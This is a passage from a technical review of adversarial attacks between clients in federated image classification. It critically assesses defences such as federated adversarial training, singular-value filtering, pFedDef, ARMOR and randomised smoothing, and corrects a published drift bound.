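Xiong and colleagues study attacks between clients and ask how far apart two clients' models can drift during one round of FedProx. An attacker $A$ and a victim $V$ both start from the global weights $w^t$ and take $m$ local steps. The two clients may hold different proportions of each class. Let $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ be the shares of class $c$ in their data, and let $g_c(w)$ be the average gradient of the loss over images of that class. Each local step, with learning rate $\eta$ and FedProx penalty $\mu$, is

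$$w^{s+1}=w^s-\eta\Big[\sum_c p(c)\,g_c(w^s)+\mu(w^s-w^t)\Big].$$

Subtracting the victim's step from the attacker's cancels $w^t$. The next move is to add and subtract $\sum_c p_V(c)\,g_c(w_A^s)$, which separates the effect of having different weights from the effect of having different data:

$$\begin{aligned}w_A^{s+1}-w_V^{s+1}={}&(1-\eta\mu)(w_A^s-w_V^s)\\&-\eta\sum_c p_V(c)\big[g_c(w_A^s)-g_c(w_V^s)\big]\\&-\eta\sum_c\big[p_A(c)-p_V(c)\big]g_c(w_A^s).\end{aligned}$$

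Now suppose that gradients change by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between two sets of weights, and that no class gradient at the attacker's weights after $s$ steps is longer than $G_s$. Write $d_s$ for the distance between the two models and $D$ for the difference between their class mixes. As long as $\eta\mu$ is at most 1,

$$d_{s+1}\le b\,d_s+\eta\,G_s D,\qquad b=1-\eta\mu+\eta\lambda,\qquad D=\sum_c\big|p_A(c)-p_V(c)\big|.$$

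Both clients start from the same weights, so $d_0=0$. After one step the distance is at most $\eta D G_0$, after two steps at most $\eta D(bG_0+G_1)$, and so on. If the loss changes by at most $\iota$ times the distance between two sets of weights, the gap between the two models' losses on any adversarial example $x'$ obeys

$$\big|\ell(f(w_A;x'),y)-\ell(f(w_V;x'),y)\big|\;\le\;\iota\,\eta\,D\sum_{s=0}^{m-1}b^{\,m-1-s}G_s.$$

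This is a corrected version of Xiong and colleagues' theorem. Their derivation also gives the product of the class difference and the sum over steps, but the printed theorem has a plus sign between the two. They also add up the class differences without taking absolute values, and this sum is always zero because each client's shares add up to one. If the attacker has 90% cats and 10% dogs and the victim has half of each, the differences are 0.4 and −0.4, which add up to 0, whereas $D$, which uses absolute values, is 0.8.

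With both slips, the plus sign and the missing absolute values, the class term is always zero, so the theorem's bound loses its intended dependence on the clients' class mixes. Correcting only the plus sign to a product would make the bound zero for every pair of clients, which would mean that all local models behave identically.

Under the corrected bound, clients with similar class mixes must end the round with similar losses, so an example that causes a high enough loss on the attacker's model will also fool the victim. Clients with different mixes may end up with different losses, but the bound doesn't require this, so it can't be used to show that heterogeneity will stop an attack from transferring.

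The bound is also likely to be very loose. If $b$ is 1.1 and each client takes 100 steps, the powers of $b$ alone add up to about 138,000. The bound assumes that a given class produces the same average gradient on every client, so it treats two clients with the same class mix as if they had the same images. Once every client receives the new global model, the distance between their copies returns to zero, however different their data are, so the bound matters only where clients keep using their local versions.

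In their experiments, Xiong and colleagues measured differences in class mixes with absolute values. The gap in loss grew with $D$, with Spearman coefficients above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other, and p-values near zero. These correlations are moderate, and differences in class mix leave most of the variation in the gap unexplained. If the data points were pairs of clients, the p-values are too low, because each client would appear in many pairs.

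Attack success rates drop sharply as the two models' weights move apart. This is more useful evidence than a gap in loss, because an attack can succeed despite such a gap. But the drop is hard to reconcile with the tables, where attacks on undefended models almost always succeed. If attacks often failed on victims with distant weights, the average success rate should be lower. The plots may cover different settings from the tables, or distant pairs may be rare.

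### What an operator can change

Averaging more clients per round has the most consistent evidence for lowering transfer, but it requires much more communication. A ResNet50 for CIFAR-10 has about 23.5 million weights, or 94 MB at four bytes each. Going from ten clients per round to 100 would raise uploads from about 0.9 GB to 9.4 GB per round. Downloads would increase by the same amount, and the server would have to wait for more slow devices.

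Wider averaging also sends the model to more clients more often, up to a new copy for every client in every round. An attacker who can extract those copies no longer needs to rely on a weak surrogate. Wider averaging is therefore worth considering only when the operator is confident that the weights stay hidden on the device.

Whether recruiting more clients would lower transfer is harder to judge, because Li and colleagues divided a fixed dataset among more clients, while a real federation gains data as it grows. New data should improve the model and reduce any one attacker's share, but these experiments can't show how much that lowers transfer. Nominally splitting existing clients into smaller ones would match the experiment more closely, but a malicious organisation would still hold all of its own data.

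Making the data more heterogeneous on purpose would do more harm than good. In Xiong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the clean accuracy of undefended models fell from 94.49% with even data to 87.01% with uneven data on one network, and from 88.67% to 75.56% on the other. The attacks still worked almost every time. An operator who evens out the clients' data to improve accuracy therefore gives up little proven protection.

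FedProx's penalty and the number of local steps are easier to adjust. Under the corrected bound, a weaker penalty or more local steps lets clients' models drift further apart, so attacks crafted on one client's model might transfer less often to another's. The drift can also slow training or lower accuracy, which is the problem FedProx was designed to reduce. Drift does not protect a global model whose weights every client receives.

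Before adopting any of these changes, an operator can test whether it still lowers transfer when the attacker uses a better surrogate. To test averaging, the operator would train targets with 10, 30 and 100 clients per round, stop them at the same clean accuracy, and attack each with two surrogates built from the same malicious clients' data. One surrogate would use centralised training and the other federated training, with optimiser settings matched as closely as possible. If wider averaging lowers the transfer rate only for the centralised surrogate, an attacker can get around it by switching to federated training, and the extra traffic adds very little protection.

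## Adversarial training across clients

Wider averaging and uneven data do little to stop a client that holds the finished weights. Adversarial training teaches the model to classify perturbed inputs by training it on them with their correct labels. In federated learning, the clients have to do this on their own devices because the server has no data to perturb.

The goal is to find weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even when an attacker makes the most harmful change the budget allows:

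$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$D_k$ is client $k$'s data and $n_k/n$ is its share of all the examples. PGD searches for the inner maximum, and the outer minimization is ordinary training.

### One round on the clients' devices

A client can see only its own term of the sum, so it works on that term and leaves the rest to averaging:

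1. The server sends the current global weights to the selected clients.
2. Each client takes a batch of its data and runs PGD on some of the images, using its current local weights.
3. It takes one training step on the mixture of perturbed and clean images.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 through its data and returns its new weights, which the server averages as in FedAvg.

Step 2 accounts for most of the computation. Ten PGD steps need ten forward-backward passes, and the training step needs one more. A client that perturbs half of each batch therefore does 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6 times the usual work. The perturbed images also may not target the averaged model's weak points, because each client makes them to fool its own model, whose weights drift during the round.

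Giulio Zizzo and colleagues at IBM Research introduced the method in *FAT* in December 2020. Their best results came under easy conditions, where all 51 clients took part in every round and sent an update after a single batch, so local weights had no time to drift. On a harder dataset of handwritten characters from 3,500 users, with three clients per round, training failed to converge when clients perturbed half or all of their images from the start.

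Adversarial training across clients worked when they perturbed 10% of their images for 200 rounds and 80% after that. The model then had a clean accuracy of 72.28% and an adversarial accuracy of 33.69%, compared with 82.11% and 37.21% for centralised adversarial training. Federation therefore reduced clean accuracy more than adversarial accuracy. Switching to other proportions between 50% and 90% gave adversarial accuracies as low as 27.68%, and an operator can't easily search for the best setting when the data are on other people's devices. All the models trained on these characters lost a further 10–20% in adversarial accuracy when the attack had 100 steps and 40 random restarts.

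Since 2020, much of the work has moved from small networks trained from scratch to large pretrained ones, in which clients train only a small added part. Uneven data and weak devices have become the main concerns.

### Insiders against outsiders

Kim and colleagues repeated their comparison of insiders and outsiders on adversarially trained models. Clients perturbed half of their data with the same ten-step PGD that the attackers later used.

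| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, insider | Adversarial accuracy, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| CelebA | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Fake News | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 13 points and almost stopped the outsider, against whom plain FedAvg had scored 0.02. The insider still fooled the model on about five in every eight images it would otherwise classify correctly.

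The insider does better because it computes its gradients on the hardened model, so PGD finds the weaknesses that training has left. The transfer approximation, $\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert R$, helps explain the gap. Adversarial training tends to shrink the target's gradients, which hinders both attackers, but the insider's gradient alignment $R$ is still 1. The outsider's surrogate probably relies on fragile patterns that the hardened model no longer uses, which would lower its $R$.

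That outsider seems to have used an ordinary FedAvg model as its surrogate. An outsider that also trained its surrogate adversarially would probably find perturbations that transfer better, so 0.77 may be too optimistic. A disguised client that has only its data could probably improve its attack in the same way. An evaluator should attack a hardened model with both ordinary and hardened surrogates.

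On Fake News, accuracy was 0.61, which is poor for a task with two classes, and adversarial training did nothing against insiders. Kim and colleagues therefore combined adversarial training with a separate model for each client. Their method, pFedDef, raised accuracy against insiders on CIFAR-10 to 0.48.

### Filtering images by their singular values

Xiong and colleagues put a filter in front of the network. One colour channel of an image is a grid of numbers, and singular value decomposition writes any such grid as a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a strength called a singular value. In matrix form $x = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ hold the patterns and $\Sigma$ has the singular values on its diagonal. The filter multiplies $\Sigma$, entry by entry, by a mask $M$ that the client learns during training, and then rebuilds the image:

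$$\hat{x} = U(\Sigma \odot M)V^{\top}$$

If an image had singular values of 10, 3 and 0.5 and the mask's corresponding diagonal entries were 1, 0.9 and 0.2, the rebuilt image would have singular values of 10, 2.7 and 0.1. Training is meant to weaken the patterns that adversarial perturbations exploit. The mask is as large as the image, but $\Sigma$ is zero off its diagonal, so for a channel of 32 × 32 pixels only 32 of the mask's 1,024 entries have any effect.

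Clients combine the filter with adversarial training. In each round, a client generates adversarial examples once, using PGD on a local surrogate, then trains its weights and mask together. It weights the clean and adversarial losses equally and adds FedProx's usual penalty.

The table compares this defence with federated adversarial training alone. The attack, VMIFGSM, uses momentum and gradients at points near the image so that its examples transfer better to other models. Plain FedProx had an adversarial accuracy below 1% in every row.

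| Data | Network | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, with mask | Adversarial, adversarial training | Adversarial, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | VGG11 | 93.53% | 92.62% | 81.57% | 83.26% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | WideResNet | 85.97% | 86.40% | 80.57% | 83.93% |
| CIFAR-10, heterogeneous | VGG11 | 86.14% | 83.56% | 47.52% | 52.58% |
| CIFAR-10, heterogeneous | WideResNet | 74.50% | 77.49% | 47.47% | 56.73% |
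| SVHN, IID | VGG11 | 95.69% | 95.67% | 43.13% | 48.71% |
| SVHN, IID | WideResNet | 95.69% | 95.50% | 54.90% | 56.48% |
| SVHN, heterogeneous | VGG11 | 93.56% | 94.05% | 27.64% | 28.95% |
| SVHN, heterogeneous | WideResNet | 90.75% | 92.00% | 23.47% | 25.20% |

Adversarial training provides nearly all of the protection. The mask adds 9.26 points in the best case, WideResNet on heterogeneous CIFAR-10, but under two points in three of the SVHN rows. Xiong and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, and gains that small could be due to chance. On heterogeneous SVHN, the attack still fools the defended WideResNet on about 73% of the images that the model classifies correctly when they are clean.

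The CIFAR-10 figures above 80% are surprisingly high. With the same budget of 8/255, the federated model in *FAT* had an adversarial accuracy of 35.59% against an attacker with its weights, and an insider whose local model resembles the victim's should do nearly as much damage. A result just below clean accuracy looks more like Kim and colleagues' result for an outsider, so the attacker's surrogate may have been an ordinary model trained without the defense. If so, the table gives little evidence about attacks by a client that took part in the defended training.

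It is also unclear whether the attacker could adapt to the mask. Xiong and colleagues say the attacker uses its local surrogate, but they don't say whether that surrogate includes the filter, and they report no attack designed to get past it. A real client would have the filter's code and a mask learned from its own data. The printed algorithm averages the clients' weights but not their masks, so the victim's mask may differ from the attacker's. The difference may not matter much, because the masks have so few effective entries.

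Filters have often failed against attackers who know about them. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) note in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* that earlier work defeated defences based on filtering, detection and randomisation with stronger or adaptive attacks. Singular value decomposition poses a particular risk for testers because its gradients become very large when two singular values are nearly equal, so PGD may fail for numerical reasons while the model is still easy to fool.

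A fair test would give the attacker a hardened client's model and its mask. The tester would run PGD through the filter, then repeat the attack with gradients computed as if the filter left the image unchanged. If the second attack succeeds more often, some of the filter's apparent protection came from hiding the gradient.

### Clients that have never seen most of the classes

Heterogeneous data lowered the adversarial accuracy of the WideResNet with the mask by 27 points on CIFAR-10 and 31 on SVHN. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FedAPT*, attribute this kind of loss to a "class information gap". Suppose each of ten clients holds ten of 100 classes. A client can make adversarial examples only from its own images, so its training strengthens the boundaries around its ten classes but not the other 90, while the global model has to withstand attacks on all 100.

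Their remedy is for CLIP, a public model that matches images with text. Clients leave CLIP unchanged and train prompts, short lists of numbers that go into the model alongside the images and class names. The server also averages text representations from all the clients into a shared summary called a beacon. Each client uses the beacon when it generates the prompts for its images, so its training partly accounts for classes missing from its own data.

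With ten ImageNet classes per client, adversarial accuracy against 100-step PGD was 28.36%, compared with 19.60% for the best alternative. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation by direct optimisation, the accuracies were 15.63% and 4.44%. These accuracies are low for a PGD budget of 1/255, which is an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

The lead over other methods was 8.75 points with ten classes per client and 0.7 with 100, and it disappeared when every client had all 1,000. That fits the explanation well. The beacon seems less important, because removing it lowered the score by only 1.83 points on average over 11 datasets, while the full method led by about 11 points on the same datasets in a similar setup.

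Adversarial training can even backfire in an extreme case. *RobQFL* (2025), a study of federated learning with quantum models, sorted handwritten digits by label before dividing them among clients. Its robustness score fell from 0.151 to 0.077, and the federation did best with no adversarial training. The suggested reason is that clients with different labels send conflicting updates, which cancel when the server averages them. By contrast, Kim and colleagues found that their hardened shared model resisted insiders less well as the data became more even.

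Clients can also reduce the problem by sharing some data. Dang and colleagues gave each of five clients two CIFAR-10 classes plus part of a common dataset covering every class. They trained on PGD examples and images with random noise, then attacked with the one-step fast gradient sign method.

| Data shared | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.67% | 24.54% |
| 10% | 62.40% | 50.92% |
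| 40% | 70.09% | 54.79% |
| 90% | 73.31% | 56.64% |
| 100% | 73.77% | 56.16% |

The first 10% brings most of the benefit. The adversarial accuracy figures are probably too high, because the attack is weak and the test procedure adds random noise to the images, which can disrupt a perturbation. Another result is hard to believe as it stands, because an attack shouldn't make a model more accurate. With ten clients and IID data, the model scored 77% against PGD but only 66.23% on clean images.

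Dang and colleagues also report beating CalFAT, a method that corrects for each client's class mix without sharing data. CalFAT's adversarial accuracy was 35.02%. Their own method's was 50.17% according to the text and 54.66% according to a table, but only 50.17% matches the 43.3% relative improvement they state.

Sharing data gives up part of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect, and it can help a disguised client. In one of their setups, every client received 500 shared images per class, or 5,000 in total. Ten clients together held that many in Li and colleagues' main experiment, where the images were enough to fool an undefended ResNet50 more than half the time. An operator who shares data should therefore assume that every attacker has the shared images.

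### Devices too weak to make adversarial examples

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Robustness Propagation*, estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training. Phones also have limited memory. A device can move parts of a large model in and out of storage as it trains, but *FedProphet* (2024) found that these transfers can take up most of the training time, and PGD requires more of them. Letting weak devices train smaller networks avoids the transfers but lowers both clean and adversarial accuracy, because updates made for a small network don't suit the large one.

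The simplest way to reduce computation is to take fewer attack steps. *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain-computer interfaces, uses the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one. Taking fewer steps can greatly reduce robustness. In a centralised test by Dang and colleagues, a network trained on one-step examples had 27.27% adversarial accuracy, compared with 47.05% for one trained on PGD examples, even though the test attack also used the one-step method.

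Hong and colleagues let strong devices do the work for weak ones. Their method uses batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts the average of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. Perturbed images produce different averages inside the network from clean ones, so the method keeps two sets of these statistics. A weak client has no perturbed images from which to compute the second set. For each weak client $k$, the server estimates the missing average from the strong clients $S$:

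$$\hat\mu_k = \sum_{j\in S}\alpha_j\,\mu_j$$

It does the same for the variances. The weight $\alpha_j$ is larger for strong clients whose clean statistics resemble client $k$'s. The weak client freezes the borrowed statistics and trains the other weights. During training, it passes its clean images through the network twice, once with each set of statistics.

With seven PGD steps, a strong client needs about nine passes per image and a weak one needs two. If a fifth of the clients are strong, the average is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 passes, or 38% of the number needed if every client trained adversarially. The ratio based on measured operation counts is 39%.

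On digit images from five sources, spread over 50 users, the method's adversarial accuracy was 55.8% when a fifth of the users trained adversarially and 62.0% when all did. Against AutoAttack, with few users training adversarially, it scored 48.3%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary averaging. On a harder collection of photographs and drawings, its accuracy against PGD was 28.1% when a fifth of the users trained adversarially and 35.7% when all did.

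These clients held the same classes and differed only in the style of their images, so the experiments don't show that robustness would spread to a client with classes that no strong client has. The method also needs batch normalisation. Vision transformers, now a common choice of pretrained model, normally don't use it.

*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of weights that clients train in transformers. It freezes the pretrained network and adds small matrices to it, which cuts the trainable weights of ViT-B, a medium-sized model, from about 85 million to one million. Clients share these matrices and keep their own final classification layers. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles, memory use fell from 4.86 to 2.73 GB, training time per epoch from 1,130 to 800 seconds, and upload time from 13.8 to 0.7 seconds.

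Communication is no longer much of a problem at that size, but computation still is. The schedule has 50 rounds of five local epochs, which takes about 56 hours of training on the device at 800 seconds per epoch.

With 15 clients on CIFAR-10, *Lorica* reached a clean accuracy of 60.83% and an adversarial accuracy of 57.52% against PGD. The best baseline, apart from an earlier version of the same system, reached 54.70% and 46.21%. The gains reported in the abstract, up to 55.0% in clean accuracy and 35.3% in robustness, are relative improvements over the weakest baseline. One baseline on CIFAR-100 scored 12.45% on clean images and 25.27% under PGD, which again suggests a problem with the test. The same kind of model reached 69.43% and 62.10% in a preliminary experiment without a federation, so dividing the data among clients still seems to lower both accuracies.

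### Guarantees from random noise

An adversarial accuracy shows only how a model does against the attacks someone tried. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee instead. The smoothed model classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and returns the class with the highest average probability. If that class has probability $p_A$, the runner-up has $p_B$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then no perturbation shorter than

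$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee holds however the attacker finds the perturbation, so an insider with the weights has no advantage within this radius.

The radius is usually small. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, it is 0.64 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, this allows every value to change by about three levels out of 255, while the usual budget is eight. Covering eight levels would require $p_A$ above 0.9997. More noise widens the radius if the probabilities stay the same, but it also makes images harder to classify.

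*Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) applies smoothing to federated learning. Clients train on randomly altered images and don't need PGD, so training takes little more computation than usual. Certification takes much more, because the paper uses 100 noisy copies of each image to choose the answer and 100,000 more to estimate $p_A$, with a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. An operator could certify a sample of test images this way, but certifying every input on a phone would be impractical.

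In these experiments, federated training helped most when clients had little data. When CIFAR-10 was divided among four clients, each could train a fairly robust model alone, but with 10 or 20 clients, the federated model improved certified robustness by over 20%. Those tests certified robustness to image rotation over a range of angles, so the result may not apply to pixel changes.

In a separate test that did include pixel changes, ten clients trained a shared model without noise, then each fine-tuned it on noisy versions of its own images. When the noise was small, this gave better certified accuracy than when each client trained alone with noise from the start. A federation could therefore leave robustness training to the clients that want it. But in tests with rotated and shifted images, Alfarra and colleagues found that clients' models lost certified robustness when allowed to move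 further from the global model. Giving clients different models so that attacks transfer less often may therefore make each model easier to fool on its own.

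## Giving clients different models

Even after adversarial training, an insider can mount a strong attack because all clients share the same model and its remaining weaknesses. If each client had a different model, a perturbation that fooled the attacker's model might fail on the victim's. Clients can train different models through personalised federated learning, or the server can alter the finished model separately for each client.

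### Mixing shared components

Kim and colleagues tested personalisation with FedEM, an existing method that treats each client's data as a blend of a few underlying distributions. The clients jointly train one network, or component, for each distribution. Client $c$ then predicts with its own weighted average of the components' outputs:

$$h_c(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_{c,m}\,h_m(x)$$

The mixing weights $\pi_{c,m}$ add up to one for each client, and the experiments used three components. A round of training goes like this:

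1. The server sends all the components to the clients.
2. For each training example, the client estimates how likely it is to belong to each component, given the current mixing weights and how well each component predicts the label.
3. The client updates its mixing weights to match these estimates and trains each component mainly on the examples that seem to belong to it.
4. The server averages each component across clients.

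Suppose a client's mixing weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the components assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 to an image's correct label. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.45, 0.09 and 0.02, so the image counts 80% toward the first component, 16% toward the second and 4% toward the third.

On CIFAR-10, FedEM's adversarial accuracy against insiders was 0.13, compared with zero for FedAvg. That is a small gain for a 17-point loss in clean accuracy, from 0.93 to 0.76. FedEM's design helps explain the small gain, because every client needs all three components to make predictions, so the attacker has them too. The attacker lacks only the victim's mixing weights, which amount to two unknown numbers because the three weights must add up to one.

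### Adding adversarial training

pFedDef, the defence that Kim and colleagues propose, combines FedEM with adversarial training and gives stronger devices more of the work. Each client states the largest share of its data that it can afford to perturb, $R_c$, and the operator sets a target share $G$ for the whole federation. Every client starts with the target or its own limit, whichever is lower. The algorithm then picks clients with capacity to spare and raises their shares $F_c$ in small steps, as long as this reduces the total shortfall or excess across components:

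$$\sum_m\Big|\sum_c (F_c-G)\,|D_c|\,\pi_{c,m}\Big|$$

(The printed formula has the size of the whole dataset in the target term, where each client's own size $|D_c|$ seems to be meant.)

For example, two clients might have 1,000 images each, with two components and a target of perturbing 50% of the images. The weak client can't perturb any images and has mixing weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The strong client can perturb up to 70% and has weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Meeting the target requires 700 perturbed images for one component and 300 for the other. If the strong client perturbs 50% of its images, it supplies 300 and 200, leaving a total shortfall of 500. If it perturbs 70%, it supplies 420 and 280, and the shortfall drops to 300.

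Every few rounds, clients make new adversarial examples with their current models, then continue FedEM training on the enlarged mixture. In the tests, shifting work to stronger clients helped most when few clients had resources, and clean accuracy stayed about the same. Perturbing more than 30% of the data or using more than five PGD steps brought little further benefit. Reducing this work matters because three components require roughly three times the training and communication of a single model.

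| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, insider | Adversarial accuracy, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | pFedDef | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| CelebA | FedEM | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| CelebA | pFedDef | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Fake News | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Fake News | pFedDef | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

### What the 60% gain costs

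The abstract reports a 60% relative gain in robustness against insiders. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose 18 percentage points, from 0.30 with ordinary federated adversarial training to 0.48 with pFedDef. But clean accuracy fell 14 points, from 0.80 to 0.66, and accuracy against outsiders fell 15 points, from 0.77 to 0.62.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. If 1% of inputs are insider attacks, pFedDef reduces total harm only when a successful attack does at least 77 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. If 10% are, the threshold falls to 7 times. The trade might make sense for a bank screening payments, but probably not for a photo-sorting app.

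The result is better on CelebA, where accuracy against insiders rose from 0.18 to 0.35 with no loss of clean accuracy, although accuracy against outsiders fell by eight points. The CIFAR-10 experiment suits FedEM unusually well, because Kim and colleagues built the clients' data from three underlying distributions and then gave FedEM three components. CelebA's data are divided more naturally between clients, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on that match.

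Personalisation also needs clients that differ. When Kim and colleagues made the CIFAR-10 data more even, clean accuracy fell for both FedEM and pFedDef. FedEM became easier for insiders to fool, but pFedDef became harder.

### How different the models become

Kim and colleagues attribute part of pFedDef's gain to clients' models moving further apart. Their measure of boundary distance starts from an image $x$ and a direction $d$, and finds how far the image must move in that direction before each model changes its answer. If those distances are $N_d(h,x)$ and $N_d(h',x)$, the boundary distance between the models is

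$$I_d=\big|N_d(h,x)-N_d(h',x)\big|.$$

The "legitimate" direction points to the nearest image of another class, and the adversarial direction points to an adversarial example.

| CIFAR-10 | Legitimate distance | Adversarial distance | Gradient alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedEM | 6.82 | 4.48 | 0.78 |
| pFedDef | 8.81 | 32.7 | 0.85 |
| Each client alone, adversarially trained | 26.6 | 33.3 | 1.29 |

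The sevenfold rise in adversarial distance does not by itself show that the models became proportionally more different, because adversarial training pushes boundaries away from the data. If two boundaries lie 2 and 3 units away and training moves them to 20 and 30, the difference grows from 1 to 10, although their ratio stays the same.

The gradients changed much less. If the scores are angles in radians, they correspond to cosines of about 0.71 for FedEM and 0.66 for pFedDef. Under Demontis and colleagues' approximation, that drop would weaken a transferred attack by only about 7%. Most of pFedDef's advantage over FedEM therefore probably comes from each model being harder to fool, and only a small part from greater differences between models.

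### Local tuning and the model everyone once shared

A simpler way to personalise models is local tuning, in which each client trains the finished global model a little longer on its own data. In Kim and colleagues' tests, local tuning steadily raised FedAvg's adversarial accuracy against insiders, but clean accuracy eventually fell because the models overfitted to small datasets. The adversarially trained FedAvg model, once tuned, was about as robust against insiders as pFedDef, without its three components. Tuning made little difference to pFedDef.

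These tests seem to attack from the insider's tuned model. The insider also has the global model from before tuning, which may be a better surrogate because every client's variant started there. If tuning moved two clients' weights the same distance in perpendicular directions, their models would be about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the global model. Xiong and colleagues found that attacks succeed less often as the distance between models' weights grows, so attacks from the global model could well fool more victims. Evaluators should always test attacks from both models.

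### Copies that the server alters

With a server-side method, clients can train one model by ordinary FedAvg and still receive different ones at the end. *ARMOR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this differential model distribution. It assumes that one client trains honestly and later attacks from its own copy, which is the disguised client's position. The server prepares the copies after the last round:

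1. It averages all the clients' weights into a global model. For each client, it also averages a random subset of the clients' weights, such as a quarter of them, into a "sub-federated" model.
2. It draws a different set of public images for each client and perturbs them with PGD on the global model.
3. It trains a separate copy of the global model for each client on the clean and perturbed images. A penalty pulls the copy's outputs toward those of that client's sub-federated model.

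The loss in the last step is $L=L_{\text{ce}}+\lambda L_{\text{sim}}$. $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual loss on clean and perturbed images, and $L_{\text{sim}}$ is one minus the cosine similarity between the two models' output vectors, averaged over a random subset of the images. A larger $\lambda$ makes the copies more different and less accurate.

With 35 clients on MNIST, the average adversarial example fooled 20.45% of the other clients, compared with 100% when all clients had the same model. Accuracy fell by about eight points to 90.35%, so errors rose from roughly one digit in 60 to one in ten. On CIFAR-10, the average example fooled 35.07% of the other clients, and *ARMOR* acknowledges a much larger loss of accuracy there.

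Much of the drop in transfer rate comes from the pull toward different sub-federated models. With 50 clients on MNIST, adversarial training on different images alone lowered the average transfer rate to 52.29%, with an accuracy of 95.56%. Adding the pull lowered the rate to 23.17% and the accuracy to 91.35%.

*ARMOR* includes a theorem implying that the chance of an example fooling any fixed share of clients goes to zero as the federation grows. The argument multiplies the chances of fooling particular clients but doesn't account for how many different groups of clients the attacker could fool. Suppose an example has an independent 20% chance of fooling each of 100 clients. The theorem's bound on the chance of fooling at least ten of them is $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million, while the true chance is over 99%. The experiments don't support the theorem's conclusion either. The average transfer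 rate fell from 40.89% with ten clients to 23.95% with 35, then stayed between 23% and 25% as the number of clients rose to 50.

*ARMOR* has the same gap as local tuning. All clients took part in every round, so the attacker would have had the shared model from the start of the last round, but the reported attacks appear to use only the altered copy. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adversarial examples made with copies saved well before the end of training fooled the finished model about nine times out of ten, so results for the altered copy alone may greatly understate the risk.

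### Rewriting copies without training

Training a separate copy for every client takes time. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) instead modify a finished model with a secret random seed for each recipient. They assume that recipients can see the model's answers but not its weights.

One method mixes up the output scores. Each class receives its own score plus 0.8 times that of a randomly assigned partner class. The table shows an invented image of a cat after an attack on copy A, which gives ship part of cat's score. Copy B gives dog part of cat's score instead. (The method then rescales the scores to add up to one, which doesn't change their order.)

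| Model | Cat | Dog | Ship | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying network | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Cat |
| Copy A | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.78 | Ship |
| Copy B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.38 | Cat |

The attack stops once copy A gives the wrong answer, but neither the underlying network nor copy B is fooled.

Another method adds a small watermark detector to each copy. The detector measures how close an image is to secret patterns assigned to each class and adds the result to that class's score. Tiny changes to the image sharply alter the detector's output, so an attacker's search for a weakness tends to be guided by the detector, which differs in every copy.

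The table shows the share of adversarial examples made on one copy of the CIFAR-10 model that also fooled another copy. The attacks, Boundary, HopSkipJump and GeoDA, use only the model's predicted labels.

| How the copies differ | Clean accuracy | Boundary | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 96.3% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 27.0% |
| Mixed-up scores | 94.0% | 22.7% | 34.0% | 20.5% |
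| Watermark detector | 94.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 9.2% |

The detector needs 2 KB of storage per copy and adds 0.4 milliseconds to each prediction. Training another copy took about an hour in these tests, but in a federation it would take another full training run because the data are on the clients' devices.

These low rates depend heavily on the type of attack. All three attacks search for the smallest change that fools the attacker's copy, so their examples lie just across its decision boundary. PGD uses the whole perturbation budget and can go well past the boundary. Li and colleagues used PGD and found a transfer rate of 91.48% between two centrally trained models, whereas separate training seems to stop most attacks in the table. The architectures differ, but a gap that large suggests that we can learn little from the table about an attacker who uses the full budget.

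A larger perturbation can overcome the score mixing. If it moves the underlying network's scores to 0.05 for cat, 0.90 for dog and 0.05 for ship, both copies output dog. A client who can read the weights can also remove the added detector or the score mixing and attack the underlying network directly, so rewriting is only useful when the weights stay hidden.

### Attackers with several copies

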